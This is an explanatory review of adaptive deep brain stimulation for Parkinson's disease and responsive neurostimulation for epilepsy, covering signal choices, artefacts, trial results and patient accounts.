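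Stimulation could also follow beta as planned and still be wrong. In the left hemisphere of the man with the walking problem, the current moved between 2.2 and 2.7 milliamps, but he still had slow spells. The events he logged on the device showed that his tremor returned at the lower limit, especially before his next dose of medication. His beta was low enough to bring the current down at times when he needed more of it. The team raised the lower limit to 2.4 milliamps, which cut the range that beta controlled from 0.5 to 0.3 milliamps. In four of the eight patients, the first lower limit was too low because the clinicians had tested it while medication was helping.

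### How movement can drive the current up

A beta-controlled stimulator works by negative feedback, in which more current weakens the rhythm and a weaker rhythm calls for less current. Artefact from involuntary movement can reverse this:

1. A dose of levodopa reaches its full effect and the patient develops dyskinesia. The brain's beta rhythm is low by now, so the current ought to be low too.
2. The movements add artefact to the recording over a wide range of frequencies, including the band the implant measures.
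3. The implant adds up all the power in that band, whatever its origin, and the total exceeds the upper threshold.
4. The total stays there longer than the set delay, and the current rises.
5. Extra stimulation on top of a full dose can worsen the dyskinesia, which adds more artefact.

In symbols, the device responds to

reading = brain rhythm + artefact

Suppose one more milliamp lowers the brain's beta power by 100 units. Without artefact, the reading falls by 100 and the current settles. But if the same milliamp worsens the movements enough to add 150 units of artefact, the reading rises by 50, and the device keeps increasing the current until it reaches the upper amplitude limit.

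How often this happens is unclear. Four of the eight Berlin patients had spells of dyskinesia during the adjustment period even though stimulation appeared to be adapting properly, and the team regards artefact as a possible cause. They demonstrated the artefact in only one patient, a 68-year-old woman, and during walking rather than dyskinesia. They recorded from her brain while she walked for 15 minutes and then rested for 10. During the walk, power rose across a broad range of frequencies, whereas a true beta rhythm would have produced a peak in a narrow band. The current rose as she walked and fell after she stopped, which confirms that movement artefact can raise the current. It is plausible that the extra current then worsens the movement and so produces more artefact, but nobody measured this.

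The team made three changes for her. They controlled both sides of her brain using only the recording from the right side, which picked up less artefact. They lowered the upper amplitude limit so that a false alarm could do less harm. And they increased the time the signal must stay above the threshold from the usual one to two seconds to 3.6 seconds, so that brief jolts would be ignored. Only the first change improves the signal. Lowering the amplitude limit doesn't correct the error, and the longer delay would probably not help on a long walk, when artefact can persist for minutes. She needed 13 programming visits, more than anyone else in the series.

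Koeglsperger and colleagues judge the safeguards in current devices (amplitude limits, smoothing and short pauses after each change) insufficient against movement artefact. Busch and colleagues suggest that future devices could reject implausibly large readings. Mounting the pulse generator on the skull might also reduce the artefact at its source.

### Stimulation controlled by a heartbeat

Sousa and Tinkhauser (2025), in *Being Guided by Your Brain or by Your Heart?*, describe an artefact that is harder to notice because it can occur while the patient is still. A 41-year-old patient in Bern had his pulse generator put in the left side of his chest so that it would not interfere with his tennis forehand. The heart's electrical field is strong there. His doctors saw regular peaks, at 89 a minute, in the signal that was supposed to control his stimulation.

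The peaks shrank when he raised his arms, which moves the generator away from the heart, and grew again when he lowered them. They also shrank when he held a deep breath. In single-threshold mode, the peaks triggered stimulation repeatedly, though not on every beat, because sensing paused briefly after each change. In dual-threshold mode, the averaging hid the individual beats, but the current still drifted down while his arms were up.

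Clinicians might not have noticed the fault in the home log they use to set thresholds. Beta power and heart activity both fall at night and rise during the day and with exercise, so a recording contaminated by heartbeats can show a believable daily pattern. Sousa and Tinkhauser therefore recommend the arms-up test during set-up, preferably in the fast mode. They also say that some patients might do well on stimulation guided by their heart activity. If so, a good result on an adaptive stimulator does not show that the device was responding to the brain, let alone that beta was a good signal.

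### Voluntary movement

Movement artefact falsely raises the beta reading, but actual beta power in the subthalamic nucleus falls just before a voluntary movement and stays low during it, including in people with Parkinson's disease. A stimulator controlled by beta may therefore reduce the current just as a slow, stiff patient tries to reach for a cup.

Busch, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *Single threshold adaptive deep brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease*, measured the size of this effect. They tested 12 patients a few days after surgery, nearly all of them off medication, using external equipment that could reduce the current to zero. The patients rested for three minutes and then tapped a finger for 30 seconds, and the team repeated this with nine combinations of smoothing and delay. The share of time the device spent stimulating was about 12 percentage points lower during tapping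 than at rest. When the signal had to stay above the threshold for a full second, without smoothing, the patients got no stimulation while they tapped. The team had set the threshold from a recording at rest, and they suggest that it may need recalibrating for a patient in motion.

Less stimulation during a movement does not necessarily make the movement worse. In *Beta-triggered adaptive deep brain stimulation during reaching movement in Parkinson’s disease*, He, Baig and colleagues (2023) had 13 patients reach for targets on a screen with a pen, as fast as they could, with no stimulation, continuous stimulation and beta-triggered adaptive stimulation. In the adaptive condition, the stimulator was on about 40% of the time before the reach and about 33% of the time in the second after it began. Yet the team found no significant difference between adaptive and continuous stimulation in reaction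 time, reaching speed, or finger tapping as rated by two specialists who did not know which condition was in use. Both kinds of stimulation were better than none on most of these measures.

He and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that although average beta falls during a reach, the long bursts that earlier research links to poor movement still occur, and the stimulator still responded to them. The second is that continuous stimulation weakened gamma, a faster rhythm that tends to accompany quick movements, more than adaptive stimulation did. Continuous stimulation also suppressed beta more strongly, which may have offset the disadvantage of weakening gamma.

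The same experiment gives a small example of how better control of beta may not help the patient. The team ran the adaptive mode at two speeds, averaging the signal over either 400 or 200 milliseconds. The faster version switched more often and shortened the average beta burst, as its designers had hoped, but patients showed no better movement with it. An engineer who judged the two versions by the beta recording would still have picked the faster one.

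These results cover brief arm movements within a week of surgery, when the operation can still be easing symptoms. With data from only 12 of the patients, the team could have missed a modest difference. They also cite a study of three people in which adaptive stimulation may have impaired the return from a reach. Neither experiment tested walking or balance. Dual-threshold devices take minutes to change the current, so a single reach should hardly affect them, but a long spell of activity might. Walking raised the reading in the Berlin woman because artefact outweighed any fall in the rhythm, but it could lower the reading in someone with a cleaner recording, so a clinician cannot know in advance which way a given patient's device will err.

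### When stimulation does not lower beta

In 6 of the single-threshold study's 15 recordings (a few patients contributed more than one), continuous stimulation lowered beta by less than a fifth. Busch and colleagues called these recordings non-controllable. The adaptive program still switched the current on and off, and changing its settings still changed how much stimulation the patient got, but neither affected beta at rest, so the loop was not closed. Finger tapping still lowered beta.

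The two groups of recordings did not differ in electrode position, age, severity of disease or strength of stimulation. The team suggests that inserting the lead may have temporarily disturbed the tissue, or that the contacts picked up beta from a place the current did not reach. Two of the six had a clear beta peak, so a peak does not guarantee that stimulation can change it. Busch and colleagues recommend checking with a test stimulation first, because a laborious search for better adaptive settings is unlikely to help a patient whose beta does not respond.

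A signal that responds to medication but not to stimulation might still show when a dose is wearing off, but not whether the added current is enough. With such a signal, a controller that kept raising the current until beta fell would reach its upper limit and stay there.

Even where stimulation did control beta, nobody knew how far it should fall. The best adaptive setting reduced it to 64% of its level without stimulation, and continuous stimulation reduced it to 41%. Beta rhythms have normal functions, such as helping a person stop an action, so the lower figure is not necessarily better. Thresholds still have to be set, even though, as the team points out, the pattern of brain activity an adaptive stimulator should aim for is unknown.

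### Tremor

Beta power does not track tremor and may even fall while a patient is trembling. Piña-Fuentes, van Dijk and colleagues (2020) saw how this can affect treatment in *Acute effects of adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson’s disease*. They tested 13 people who were having their batteries replaced, on average seven years after their first operation. With the old battery out and the patient awake under local anaesthetic, the team connected the leads to an external device and tried no stimulation, continuous stimulation and adaptive stimulation for about five minutes each. Three specialists scored videos of the tests without knowing which condition each video showed.

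Adaptive and continuous stimulation improved motor scores about equally (12.3 and 12.6, against 15.8 without stimulation; lower is better). Tremor scores fell from 6.1 without stimulation to 2.5 with adaptive and 1.3 with continuous stimulation, and the difference between adaptive and continuous was not significant. But in two of the five patients who had obvious tremor during the test, tremor came back when the adaptive program switched the current off.

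The team proposes that tremor can keep the stimulator off. When the current doesn't fully suppress a tremor, the tremor weakens the beta rhythm, the reading falls below the threshold, and the device stops stimulating. The patient goes on shaking until beta recovers enough to switch the current back on. This is the reverse of the dyskinesia problem, because here a symptom lowers the reading and so stops its own treatment. They suggest remedies including a lower threshold, shorter gaps between bursts of stimulation, and a minimum current above zero. A later study by He and colleagues found a clearer difference in its patients, whose tremor at rest was significantly worse on adaptive than on continuous stimulation, though still better than with none.

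Recent studies of people using adaptive stimulation at home have not found this. In Berlin, the average tremor score was 2.54 on continuous stimulation and 2.56 on adaptive, and no patient's tremor changed significantly. *Adaptive deep brain stimulation for tremor control in Parkinson's disease* (Ramirez-Zamora, Herrington and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the ADAPT-PD data for 60 participants. On a 40-point tremor scale, scores were 0.9 points better on dual-threshold control than on continuous stimulation, and no different on single-threshold control. Among the 20 people who rated their own tremor as at least mild, the dual-threshold improvement was 2.2 points.

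The lower limit on the current is a simpler explanation for why tremor did not get worse, although Ramirez-Zamora and colleagues credit the rhythm used for control with the improvement. The laboratory devices switched off completely, whereas the home devices stopped at the lower limit set by the clinician, and in most of the Berlin patients the upper limit was somewhat above their old fixed setting. If the lower limit is the reason, tremor patients do well because changes in beta can reduce their stimulation only slightly, and it would be a mistake to lower the limit on the strength of these results. The ADAPT-PD figures are also weakened by the lack of blinding and the loss of people who did badly during set-up.

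### Better scores without better walking

The 62-year-old man with the walking problem completed his programming, and his questionnaires showed better overall well-being and general movement on adaptive stimulation. He went back to continuous stimulation anyway. Adaptive stimulation had not improved his episodes of festination, in which the steps become short and hurried and the person can pitch forward.

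In ADAPT-PD, some people preferred adaptive stimulation although their diaries showed fewer good hours, whereas this patient turned it down despite better scores. His choice is understandable, because walking was his chief complaint from the start and averaging two weeks of questionnaires gives it no special weight. A questionnaire given six times a day can also easily miss a frightening episode that lasts seconds. Busch and colleagues say that walking problems were harder to treat with this method than large swings between good and bad hours.

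The other person who went back, the man whose thresholds had come from a clinic recording, had only mild difficulty with fine hand movements. He decided that the benefit he could expect did not justify more visits. No motor score includes the hours a patient spends at the clinic, which were the deciding factor for him.

### Weeks at the minimum current

Clinicians chose the measurements in all these studies. Benjamin Stecher describes a failure from the patient's side in *The Pros and Cons of Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation (aDBS)* (2026), posted on his website, Tomorrow Edition, in September. Stecher has also praised the treatment. According to Being Patient's *Reprogramming the Brain*, he learned at 29 that he had Parkinson's disease, received his implant in 2021 and later said that adaptive stimulation had almost "wiped away" many of his symptoms. He and his neurologist, Alfonso Fasano,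 wrote a book about it, also called *Reprogramming the Brain* (2024). Its cover describes the decision to turn on his adaptive settings as the first of its kind in a North American clinical trial.

Stecher writes that for several weeks his device kept dropping to the lowest current his clinic had allowed. That level suited him during sleep but was too low for the day. He became slower than he had been in a long time. His speech slurred, he shuffled and froze more often, and he fell a few times. He attributes the drops in current to a beta signal too weak for the device to detect, and notes that beta can drop out even as symptoms get worse.

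He could not correct it himself. Continuous stimulation had let him make small adjustments, but the adaptive mode did not, so even a minor change required a clinic appointment. He could still switch out of the adaptive mode, and he did, though he felt some guilt about the hours his doctors had spent tuning it. In *How I've begun adapting to adaptive DBS*, published in Parkinson's News Today, another patient describes a remote control that can also pause adaptation and return to the default settings.

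This is one person's report, without device logs. His description resembles the stuck hemispheres in Berlin, and his beta may have weakened. A threshold set too high, or made too high by drift, would have felt the same to him. His symptoms could also have worsened for some other reason while the current happened to be low. The slurred speech is ambiguous too, because too much stimulation can also cause it. Piña-Fuentes and colleagues studied patients whose speech suffered from stimulation, and listeners understood 84% of these patients' words on adaptive stimulation and 74% on continuous stimulation.

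Whatever the cause, his account suggests a weakness in the control rule. Beta may be low because the patient is well or because the device no longer detects the rhythm, and the controller lowers the current in both cases. Koeglsperger and colleagues, whose review Fasano co-wrote, advise keeping patients without a reliable control signal on continuous stimulation. A clinician can follow that advice when choosing patients, but the threshold rule does not switch a patient back to continuous stimulation if the signal fades months later. A more cautious design might return to the patient's old fixed setting when the signal stayed low for unusually long, though this would overtreat some people who were simply doing well.

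In a note under the article, Fasano wrote that adaptive stimulation "is able to do more than just detect Beta frequencies" and that clinicians were learning more every day now that it was on the market. As Stecher's doctor and co-author, he knows the case well but is not a neutral judge. He answers the complaint that the field relies too much on beta, but he does not explain the weeks of stimulation at the minimum or say whether patients should be able to adjust the limits.

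Stecher wants devices to use data from wearable sensors, which he thinks capture tremor, walking and balance more faithfully than brain signals do. *Device-embedded accelerometry complements neural signals for tracking parkinsonian motor states* (2026) examines a motion sensor already built into the implant as an addition to neural recordings. Such a sensor might have shown that Stecher was up and moving while his current was at its night-time level, and it might also help a device detect when walking is causing artefact in the recording. But the movement scores from the watches in ADAPT-PD did not match the standard clinical measures, and Koeglsperger and colleagues note that the first stimulators to respond to movement mostly detect that a person is moving, not whether the movement is a symptom. A motion sensor alone would have had trouble distinguishing the Berlin woman's walking from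 her dyskinesia.

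## Choosing a signal to fit the symptom: gamma rhythms and walking

Because of beta's failures, several teams have looked for a different control signal. A group at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) searched each patient's recordings for the signal that best tracked his most bothersome symptom. Two other groups, one of them also at UCSF, looked for signals that show when a person is walking or swinging a leg. All three approaches seem to have helped some patients, although the trials had only four or five participants each. Part of the benefit may have come from the researchers' decisions about what to treat rather than from the new signals.

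### A target chosen by the patient

*Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation versus conventional stimulation in Parkinson's disease* (2024) reports a blinded trial in four men. *Personalized chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation outperforms conventional stimulation in Parkinson's disease* (Oehrn, Cernera and colleagues, 2023) describes three of them in more detail. These men had both leads in the subthalamic nucleus and a strip of electrodes on the surface of the brain, over the areas that control movement and process touch. Their research implant could record from both places.

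An independent neurologist first tuned each man's continuous stimulation for 11 to 31 months, and the men could make adjustments at home. Unlike ADAPT-PD, the trial therefore compared adaptive stimulation with carefully tuned continuous treatment.

Each man then named the movement problem that still bothered him most. Two named slowness, and the third named dystonia, an involuntary muscle contraction, in his leg. The team also picked an opposite symptom for each man, one that appeared when treatment was too strong, such as dyskinesia. The controller had to reduce the first symptom without worsening the second. Otherwise, a device could have relieved slowness by giving more current all day, but caused more dyskinesia.

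The neurologist set the upper amplitude limit at a strength that controlled the slow state without side effects such as slurred speech. The lower limit avoided side effects while medication was working but did not let slowness return. The limits were typically 0.5 to 1 milliamp above and below the old fixed setting. The team then recorded each man on and off medication, at both limits, first in the clinic and later at home. They searched every frequency from 2 to 100 hertz at three recording sites for the power that best predicted each man's symptoms.

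They also checked how stimulation affected each candidate signal. If a device lowers the current when a signal is high, but more current also strengthens that signal, the two can form a loop. Once the signal crosses the threshold, the device lowers the current, which weakens the signal, so the device raises the current again. Stimulation would then cycle up and down while the patient's condition stayed the same. The team ruled out signals that could cause this.

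### A rhythm at half the pulse rate

The best signal in all four men was a narrow gamma rhythm, which usually lies between 60 and 90 hertz and appears when levodopa is working. When stimulation is strong enough, the rhythm often shifts to exactly half the pulse rate, for example to 65 hertz at 130 pulses a second. This shift, called entrainment, lets engineers know in advance which frequency to monitor.

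Oehrn and colleagues give several reasons to think the signal comes from the brain, although its frequency, exactly half the pulse rate, suggests an artefact of the stimulator. The signal rises and falls with medication and sleep even when the stimulation stays the same. It is often stronger at the brain's surface than beside the electrode that delivers the pulses. It can also take time to fade after the stimulator is switched off, whereas an electrical artefact should vanish at once.

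In the three men, gamma was high when they had too much movement and fell by 33 to 96% when those periods ended. The controller therefore lowered the current when gamma was high and raised it when gamma was low, the opposite of what a beta controller does. It averaged the signal over up to a minute, and a typical period at the higher current lasted about an hour and a half.

Beta did much worse in the same recordings. With stimulation off and no medication, four of the five hemispheres had a beta peak, so beta would have looked like a reasonable choice. At home with stimulation on, beta reliably tracked symptoms in only one of the five. Adding beta to gamma raised the accuracy of symptom prediction from 0.75 to 0.76, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

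### What the gamma controller achieved

The men spent about a month on each kind of stimulation, in alternating blocks of two to four days, without being told which was on. All three men in the earlier account spent significantly less time with their most bothersome symptom on adaptive stimulation. The opposite symptom improved in one man and did not change significantly in the other two. Quality of life improved in two. The third had already rated his overall health at about 90% on continuous stimulation, so he had little room to improve.

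UCSF's announcement, *Taming Parkinson’s Disease with Intelligent Brain Pacemakers* (Marks, 2024), says that the treatment reduced the most bothersome symptoms by 50%. Live Science's *Real-time brain stimulation slashes Parkinson's symptoms by half in trial* reports that lead author Carina Oehrn said it halved their duration. The difference matters because only one of the three men rated his main symptom as significantly less severe. The other two had their main symptom for less of the day, but it was about as severe when it occurred.

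This is better evidence for adaptation than the unblinded comparison in ADAPT-PD, but it doesn't show how much the timing contributed. The men spent three-quarters of their waking hours at the higher current and received about 15% more electrical energy during the day than on continuous stimulation, so some of the relief from slowness could have come from the extra current. But the opposite symptoms did not get worse, which suggests that the device lowered the current at roughly the right times. As in ADAPT-PD, replaying the same changes at unrelated times would test the effect of timing directly.

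The gamma controller kept the current at the higher level for 96% of the night, though nobody had chosen this as a treatment goal. Gamma fades during sleep, and the controller responded as it would to a shortage of movement. A beta controller would lower the current instead, but neither signal shows what a sleeping person needs. Oehrn and colleagues checked sleep separately and were prepared to add a second signal if it got worse. *Personalized deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (2024), a summary from the US National Institutes of Health, reports that the treatment did not harm sleep or increase depression or anxiety.

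### Too much movement, or just enough

The UCSF controller reduces stimulation when gamma is strong, but other research links the same rhythm to good movement. *Gamma entrainment induced by deep brain stimulation as a biomarker* found the entrained rhythm in 15 of 19 patients. It grew stronger during repeated movements, and patients with it moved faster than those without it. Wiest, Tinkhauser and colleagues (2021), in *Subthalamic deep brain stimulation induces finely-tuned gamma oscillations*, tested 14 patients who had gone without medication overnight. In about a third of them, stimulation produced the rhythm without any dyskinesia. A commentary, *Gamma entrainment as a functional target in deep brain stimulation*, presents the rhythm as worth encouraging.

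These findings are compatible if gamma increases as movement becomes easier and keeps increasing when movement becomes excessive. A controller would then need a threshold for how much gamma is too much in a particular patient. The UCSF team set each man's threshold by comparing his signal with his symptoms over several days at home, so another patient's threshold, or a general rule that gamma is bad, would not be an adequate substitute.

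Gamma may share beta's weakness during voluntary movement. It rises when a person moves, so this controller reduces the current, as a beta controller does. *Cortico-basal oscillations index naturalistic movements during deep brain stimulation* found that the entrained rhythm at the brain's surface increases with everyday movement, so the problem extends beyond laboratory tapping tasks. The long averaging in the UCSF device should stop a single reach from having much effect, but a long walk might still look like a strong response to medication.

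### Stimulation in step with the leg

Walking problems often respond poorly to DBS, and settings chosen for stiffness or tremor can make them worse. A beta or gamma controller that works over minutes follows a patient's general state, but each step lasts about half a second. In *Adaptive deep brain stimulation for dynamic gait control in Parkinson’s disease* (Louie, Balakid and colleagues, 2026), Doris Wang's group at UCSF tested changing the current within each step in five patients with leads in the globus pallidus internus and electrode strips on the brain's surface.

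Each side of the brain mainly controls the opposite leg, so the left implant was meant to detect when the right leg was swinging forward, raise the current from half to all of the patient's usual amplitude, and lower it again when the swing ended. The changes took 100 to 500 milliseconds.

To find a signal, the team simulated every frequency band from 2.5 to 50 hertz at each recording site, with 15 thresholds. They then tried the 20 most accurate candidates in the patients. The best signal came from the pallidum in four hemispheres and from the brain's surface in the other five, and it sometimes differed between the two sides of one brain. Tuning took an average of 6.4 visits of about five hours each.

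The team defined the accuracy of detection as

accuracy = (time correctly marked as swing + time correctly marked as not swing) ÷ total time

Average accuracy was 18.6% above chance, with chance defined as the share of time the leg spent swinging. This baseline is low, because a leg normally swings for about 40% of the walking cycle, and a device that never detected a swing would be right about 60% of the time. Even if the 18.6% means percentage points, the implants were probably right a little under 60% of the time. They may have detected many swings, because overall accuracy does not distinguish missed swings from false alarms, but the figure is weak evidence of precise timing.

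In the clinic, steps became somewhat more symmetrical. Step length and timing also became less variable on average, but with five patients these changes were not statistically significant. Only three patients went on to the double-blind test at home. Of the other two, one lived far away and one needed a wheelchair because his disease had progressed.

At home, each of the three patients spent 8 to 10 days on continuous stimulation, on the original adaptive setting, and on a reversed setting that lowered the current during the swing. They reported fewer falls on the original adaptive setting than on continuous stimulation. The odds of a day being in a lower category of falls were about four times as high, but the confidence interval ran from 1.07 to 20. One patient never fell under any setting, so the result depends on the other two. One of them had fewer falls but more freezing, in which the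 feet seem stuck to the floor. The patients reported significantly worse stiffness on both adaptive settings, mainly because of the patient who never fell.

The reversed setting tests the theory that extra current during the swing helps. If it does, giving less at that moment should do harm. But average stride length rose by 4.7% on the reversed setting and by 0.9% on the original one, and both made steps slightly more symmetrical. Only the original setting significantly reduced falls, so timing may matter for falls, but the evidence is weak.

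Another possibility is that these patients walked better with less current. With perfect detection and a leg in the air 40% of the time, the average amplitudes during walking, as a share of the usual setting, would be:

original: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7

reversed: 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8

A fourth condition, with the current held constant at 70 or 80% of the usual amplitude, would show whether varying the current within each step adds any benefit.

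### Separate settings for sitting and walking

Eduardo Moraud's group in Lausanne took a slower approach, changing the stimulation when a person starts or stops walking. In *Activity-dependent adaptive deep brain stimulation improves gait in Parkinson’s disease*, Scafa, de Seta and colleagues (2026) first recorded from the subthalamic nucleus in 35 people within a week of surgery, as they sat, stood and walked. Without medication or stimulation, gamma power rose and upper-beta power fell as the legs worked harder. Changes in lower-beta power varied from person to person.

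The team trained a classifier for each person to estimate from the recording whether they were sitting, standing or walking. Each classifier was a random forest, a large set of simple decision trees that vote on the answer. When the team replayed the recordings in order, the classifiers scored 66.5% on a combined measure of missed and false detections. When the same people were on levodopa and stimulation, the score fell to 38.2%, not far above guessing among three activities. Levodopa had strengthened the gamma and upper-beta changes that went with movement, while stimulation had weakened them.

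A separate classifier trained on treatment restored most of the accuracy, but it failed when treatment stopped. One classifier trained on both conditions also did badly, because walking in one condition could look like sitting in the other. The solution was to add a second layer:

1. One classifier learns the activities with levodopa and stimulation, and another learns them with stimulation alone.
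2. A third classifier looks at 18 to 20 seconds of recording at a time, long enough to smooth over individual steps, and estimates whether levodopa is working.
3. The program uses that estimate to decide which activity classifier to trust.

In nine people, this scored about 11 percentage points higher than the better of the two single classifiers. A similar arrangement still worked when stimulation amplitude changed in four other people.

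The implant could run only a much simpler version. It could monitor one frequency band on each side and respond when power crossed a threshold, so the team limited it to telling sitting from walking. An external computer estimated the medication state to guide the choice of settings. Four people with persistent walking problems tried this version, and they needed quite different treatment:

| Participant | Main walking problem | Current while walking | Drawback of using that setting all the time |
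|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Right leg blocked | Lower | Loses the high current that controls arm stiffness |
| P2 | Freezing when levodopa is low | Higher | Neck stiffness, impaired speech |
| P3 | Dystonia in the right leg, freezing | Lower | Arm stiffness |
| P4 | Weak right leg, tires quickly | Higher | Dyskinesia |

Raising the current during walking for all four patients would have suited two of them and probably harmed the other two. P4 had already used beta-controlled stimulation for three months and was satisfied with it overall, but he regularly overrode it to turn the current up when he walked. P3 had also tried it but had gone back to continuous stimulation.

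With the new settings, P2 froze on one of six attempts at an obstacle course, compared with all six on continuous stimulation. The other three patients' walking patterns moved closer to those of healthy people. Where the experiment allowed it, neither patients nor assessors knew which stimulation was on. Each person used the system outside the laboratory for only 17 to 41 minutes. Scafa and colleagues warn that relying on a single frequency band makes the control fragile, and that the classifiers will need retraining over longer periods.

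### Two kinds of activity in the beta band

In both the gamma trial and the Lausanne recordings, treatment changed what could be inferred from a brain signal. *Device-embedded accelerometry complements neural signals for tracking parkinsonian motor states* helps explain why beta is affected, using a larger set of recordings from UCSF. The recordings cover more than 1,900 hours of daily life in 11 patients, about half before they started stimulation and half during continuous stimulation. Wrist monitors scored slowness and dyskinesia every two minutes.

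A plot of the power at each frequency usually has a smooth background that slopes down towards higher frequencies, with a few bumps on top. The bumps are periodic activity, produced by rhythms that repeat at a particular rate. The background is aperiodic activity, which has no single rhythm and probably reflects the irregular firing of many neurons. Researchers separate the two by fitting a curve:

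log P(f) = offset − exponent × log f + bumps

P(f) is the power at frequency f. The offset sets the overall height of the background, and the exponent sets how steeply it falls.

A typical beta-controlled implant measures total power in the chosen band, which includes both the periodic beta rhythm and the aperiodic background. In the subthalamic nucleus, power in the rhythm rose and power in the background fell as slowness got worse. As an invented example, suppose the rhythm contributes 20 units and the background 80 while a patient is moving well. When the patient slows down, the rhythm rises to 40 and the background falls to 60. The total is 100 both times, so a threshold on total power would not register the change.

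Before stimulation, the average correlation between slowness and power in the lower beta band was 0.26 for periodic power and −0.08 for total power. Separating periodic power from the background therefore helps, though a correlation of 0.26 is still weak. The figures also average over whole hemispheres, and total power may work well in a patient whose background is steady.

With continuous stimulation on, even periodic beta correlated less strongly with symptoms, and the correlation was reversed in more hemispheres. This is probably because stimulation suppresses the rhythm, leaving less of it to vary with symptoms. Stimulation did less to weaken the correlations between symptoms and either aperiodic activity in the subthalamic nucleus or periodic activity at the brain's surface.

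The weaker correlation shows that stimulation had changed the relationship between beta and the symptom. Successful control cannot explain it, because the current did not respond to beta. A controller that holds beta steady can weaken the correlation even when beta is the right signal to measure, just as a good thermostat stops indoor temperature from following the weather. The dual-threshold set-up in ADAPT-PD checked whether current changes beta, but not whether beta still follows symptoms once the current is on.

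The gamma team's method avoids part of this problem because it tests signals across the whole range of current the device will use, but it doesn't guarantee that a signal's relationship to a symptom will last. *Dynamic neural states underpin motor symptom severity in Parkinson's disease* found a recurring pattern of brain activity during which stronger high-frequency gamma in the subthalamic nucleus went with worse slowness, the reverse of the usual relationship. The finding concerns broader gamma activity rather than the entrained rhythm, but it suggests that the relationship between a signal and a symptom can also change from one brain state to another.

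### What motion sensors add

Stimulation can change a brain rhythm directly, but it changes a motion sensor's reading mainly by changing how the person moves. Eight of the 11 patients had usable recordings from the motion sensors inside their chest implants. Irregularity in acceleration tracked slowness best, and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, tracked dyskinesia best. Motion predicted the wrist monitors' scores better than brain signals did, with and without stimulation.

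The predictions were still modest. Motion and brain signals together explained about 29% of the variation in slowness scores without stimulation and about 25% with it. Leaving out the electrodes on the brain's surface barely changed the result, with motion and the subthalamic signal alone explaining 28%. That is useful for future devices because ordinary DBS patients do not have surface electrodes.

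The comparison also favours the motion sensor, as the study acknowledges, because the wrist scores are calculated from movement. A person who sits still to read and one who is too stiff to get up can produce similar readings. The man with leg dystonia in the gamma trial had to keep a diary because his watch could not measure his main complaint. Slurred speech, pain and low mood may not affect the sensor at all.

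Combining the brain signal with a movement sensor could catch some of these errors. If the brain signal suggests that a patient is doing well but the patient has hardly moved since breakfast, a device could hold the current steady and check with the patient. That would be safer than lowering the current, although the sensor could not distinguish a stiff patient from one who was sitting and reading.

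### Does a better signal change the objective?

Separating periodic from aperiodic beta, or adding a motion sensor, leaves the objective largely unchanged. The device is still meant to reduce slowness without causing dyskinesia, but it has a better estimate of both.

The gamma trial changed the objective mostly through the patient's choice of symptom and the condition that the opposite symptom must not worsen. Although their complaints differed, all four men ended up with the same type of signal, probably because gamma shows how strongly levodopa is acting rather than which symptom a person minds most. The men's priorities affected the amplitude limits, the thresholds, and the standard the team used to judge success. Once the controller was running, it responded only to gamma, so if a man's slowness improved and his speech became the main problem, someone would have to reprogram it. Oehrn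 and colleagues suggest updating the settings automatically from wearable scores or patients' reports, which would bring those reports into the controller's training.

In the Lausanne study, the device uses the signal to detect walking, not to measure the symptom. When it detects walking, it applies a setting that a clinician has found helpful for that person's walking, and it would keep applying that setting even if the person's gait got worse. This still changes the objective, because the clinician can now choose one balance between symptoms for sitting and another for walking.

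A better recording cannot show how to balance easier walking against clearer speech. For P2, a higher current eased freezing but impaired speech, so a device that raises the current during walking could make it harder to talk with a friend on a walk. P2 might accept that at a busy crossing but resent it in the park, yet the implant detects walking in both places and gives the same current.

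## Epilepsy: a device built to stop seizures that seems to work another way

People with epilepsy have repeated seizures, in which large groups of neurons fire together abnormally. Drugs fail to control the seizures of about a third of them. If the seizures start in one small area, called the seizure focus, a surgeon can sometimes remove it, but usually not if the tissue also supports speech or movement, or if there is a focus on each side of the brain. For these patients, NeuroPace makes the RNS (responsive neurostimulation) System, an implant that briefly stimulates the brain when it detects a preset pattern of activity. The FDA approved it in 2013.

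Rao and Rolston (2023), in *Unearthing the mechanisms of responsive neurostimulation for epilepsy*, write that the developers of the RNS System meant it to be a "seizure stopper", much as an implanted defibrillator stops a dangerous heart rhythm. Patients who have the implant do tend to have far fewer seizures, but clear recordings of it stopping one are uncommon. Many patients do well even though the device may seldom do what it was built for, whereas some of the Parkinson's patients did badly while their stimulators followed beta as intended.

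### How the device detects a seizure

The stimulator sits in the skull and connects to two leads with four electrodes each. The leads go into the brain or onto its surface, at the focus or, more recently, in an area to which seizures spread (Boddeti, McAfee and colleagues, 2022, *Responsive Neurostimulation for Seizure Control*). The implant samples the voltage between neighbouring electrodes 250 times a second.

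It can watch two of these channels for signs of a seizure, using three main detectors. Sisterson, Wozny and colleagues (2020), in *A Rational Approach to Understanding and Evaluating Responsive Neurostimulation*, list them as line length, area and bandpass. If x(t) is the voltage at sample t, the first two are, in essence:

line length = Σ |x(t) − x(t−1)|

area = Σ |x(t)|

Line length adds up how far the signal moves from each sample to the next, and area adds up how far it lies from zero. Suppose eight samples read 10, 10, −10, −10, 10, 10, −10, −10. The area is 80 and the line length is 60. If the wave doubles in speed, to 10, −10, 10, −10 and so on, the area is still 80 but the line length rises to 140. A seizure that begins with fast, small waves may therefore show up in line length before it shows up in area. The bandpass detector counts waves of a chosen speed that exceed a set size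 and duration. *Advances in epilepsy surgery* finds no single best method and favours combining methods to suit the patient. The RNS System allows up to four detector settings, in two pairs.

When the signal matches a stored pattern, the device delivers a burst of pulses. The recommended first setting is 200 pulses a second for a tenth of a second, or about 20 pulses. The device can stimulate up to five times in a row during one episode, and the clinician also limits the number of stimulations per day. That limit averaged about 2,000 in the 12 Pittsburgh patients whom Sisterson and colleagues studied.

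For roughly the first month, the implant only records. Patients keep a diary of their seizures, and the clinical team adjusts the detectors until they seem accurate enough to switch stimulation on. After that, the Pittsburgh team reviewed the data about once a month and changed the settings 3.7 times a year on average. They mainly looked at the number of detections a day, the number of unusually long ones, and how often the signal went off the scale. They also asked the patients how they were. If the response is poor, clinicians usually raise the charge delivered per square centimetre of electrode.

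### Stopping a seizure early

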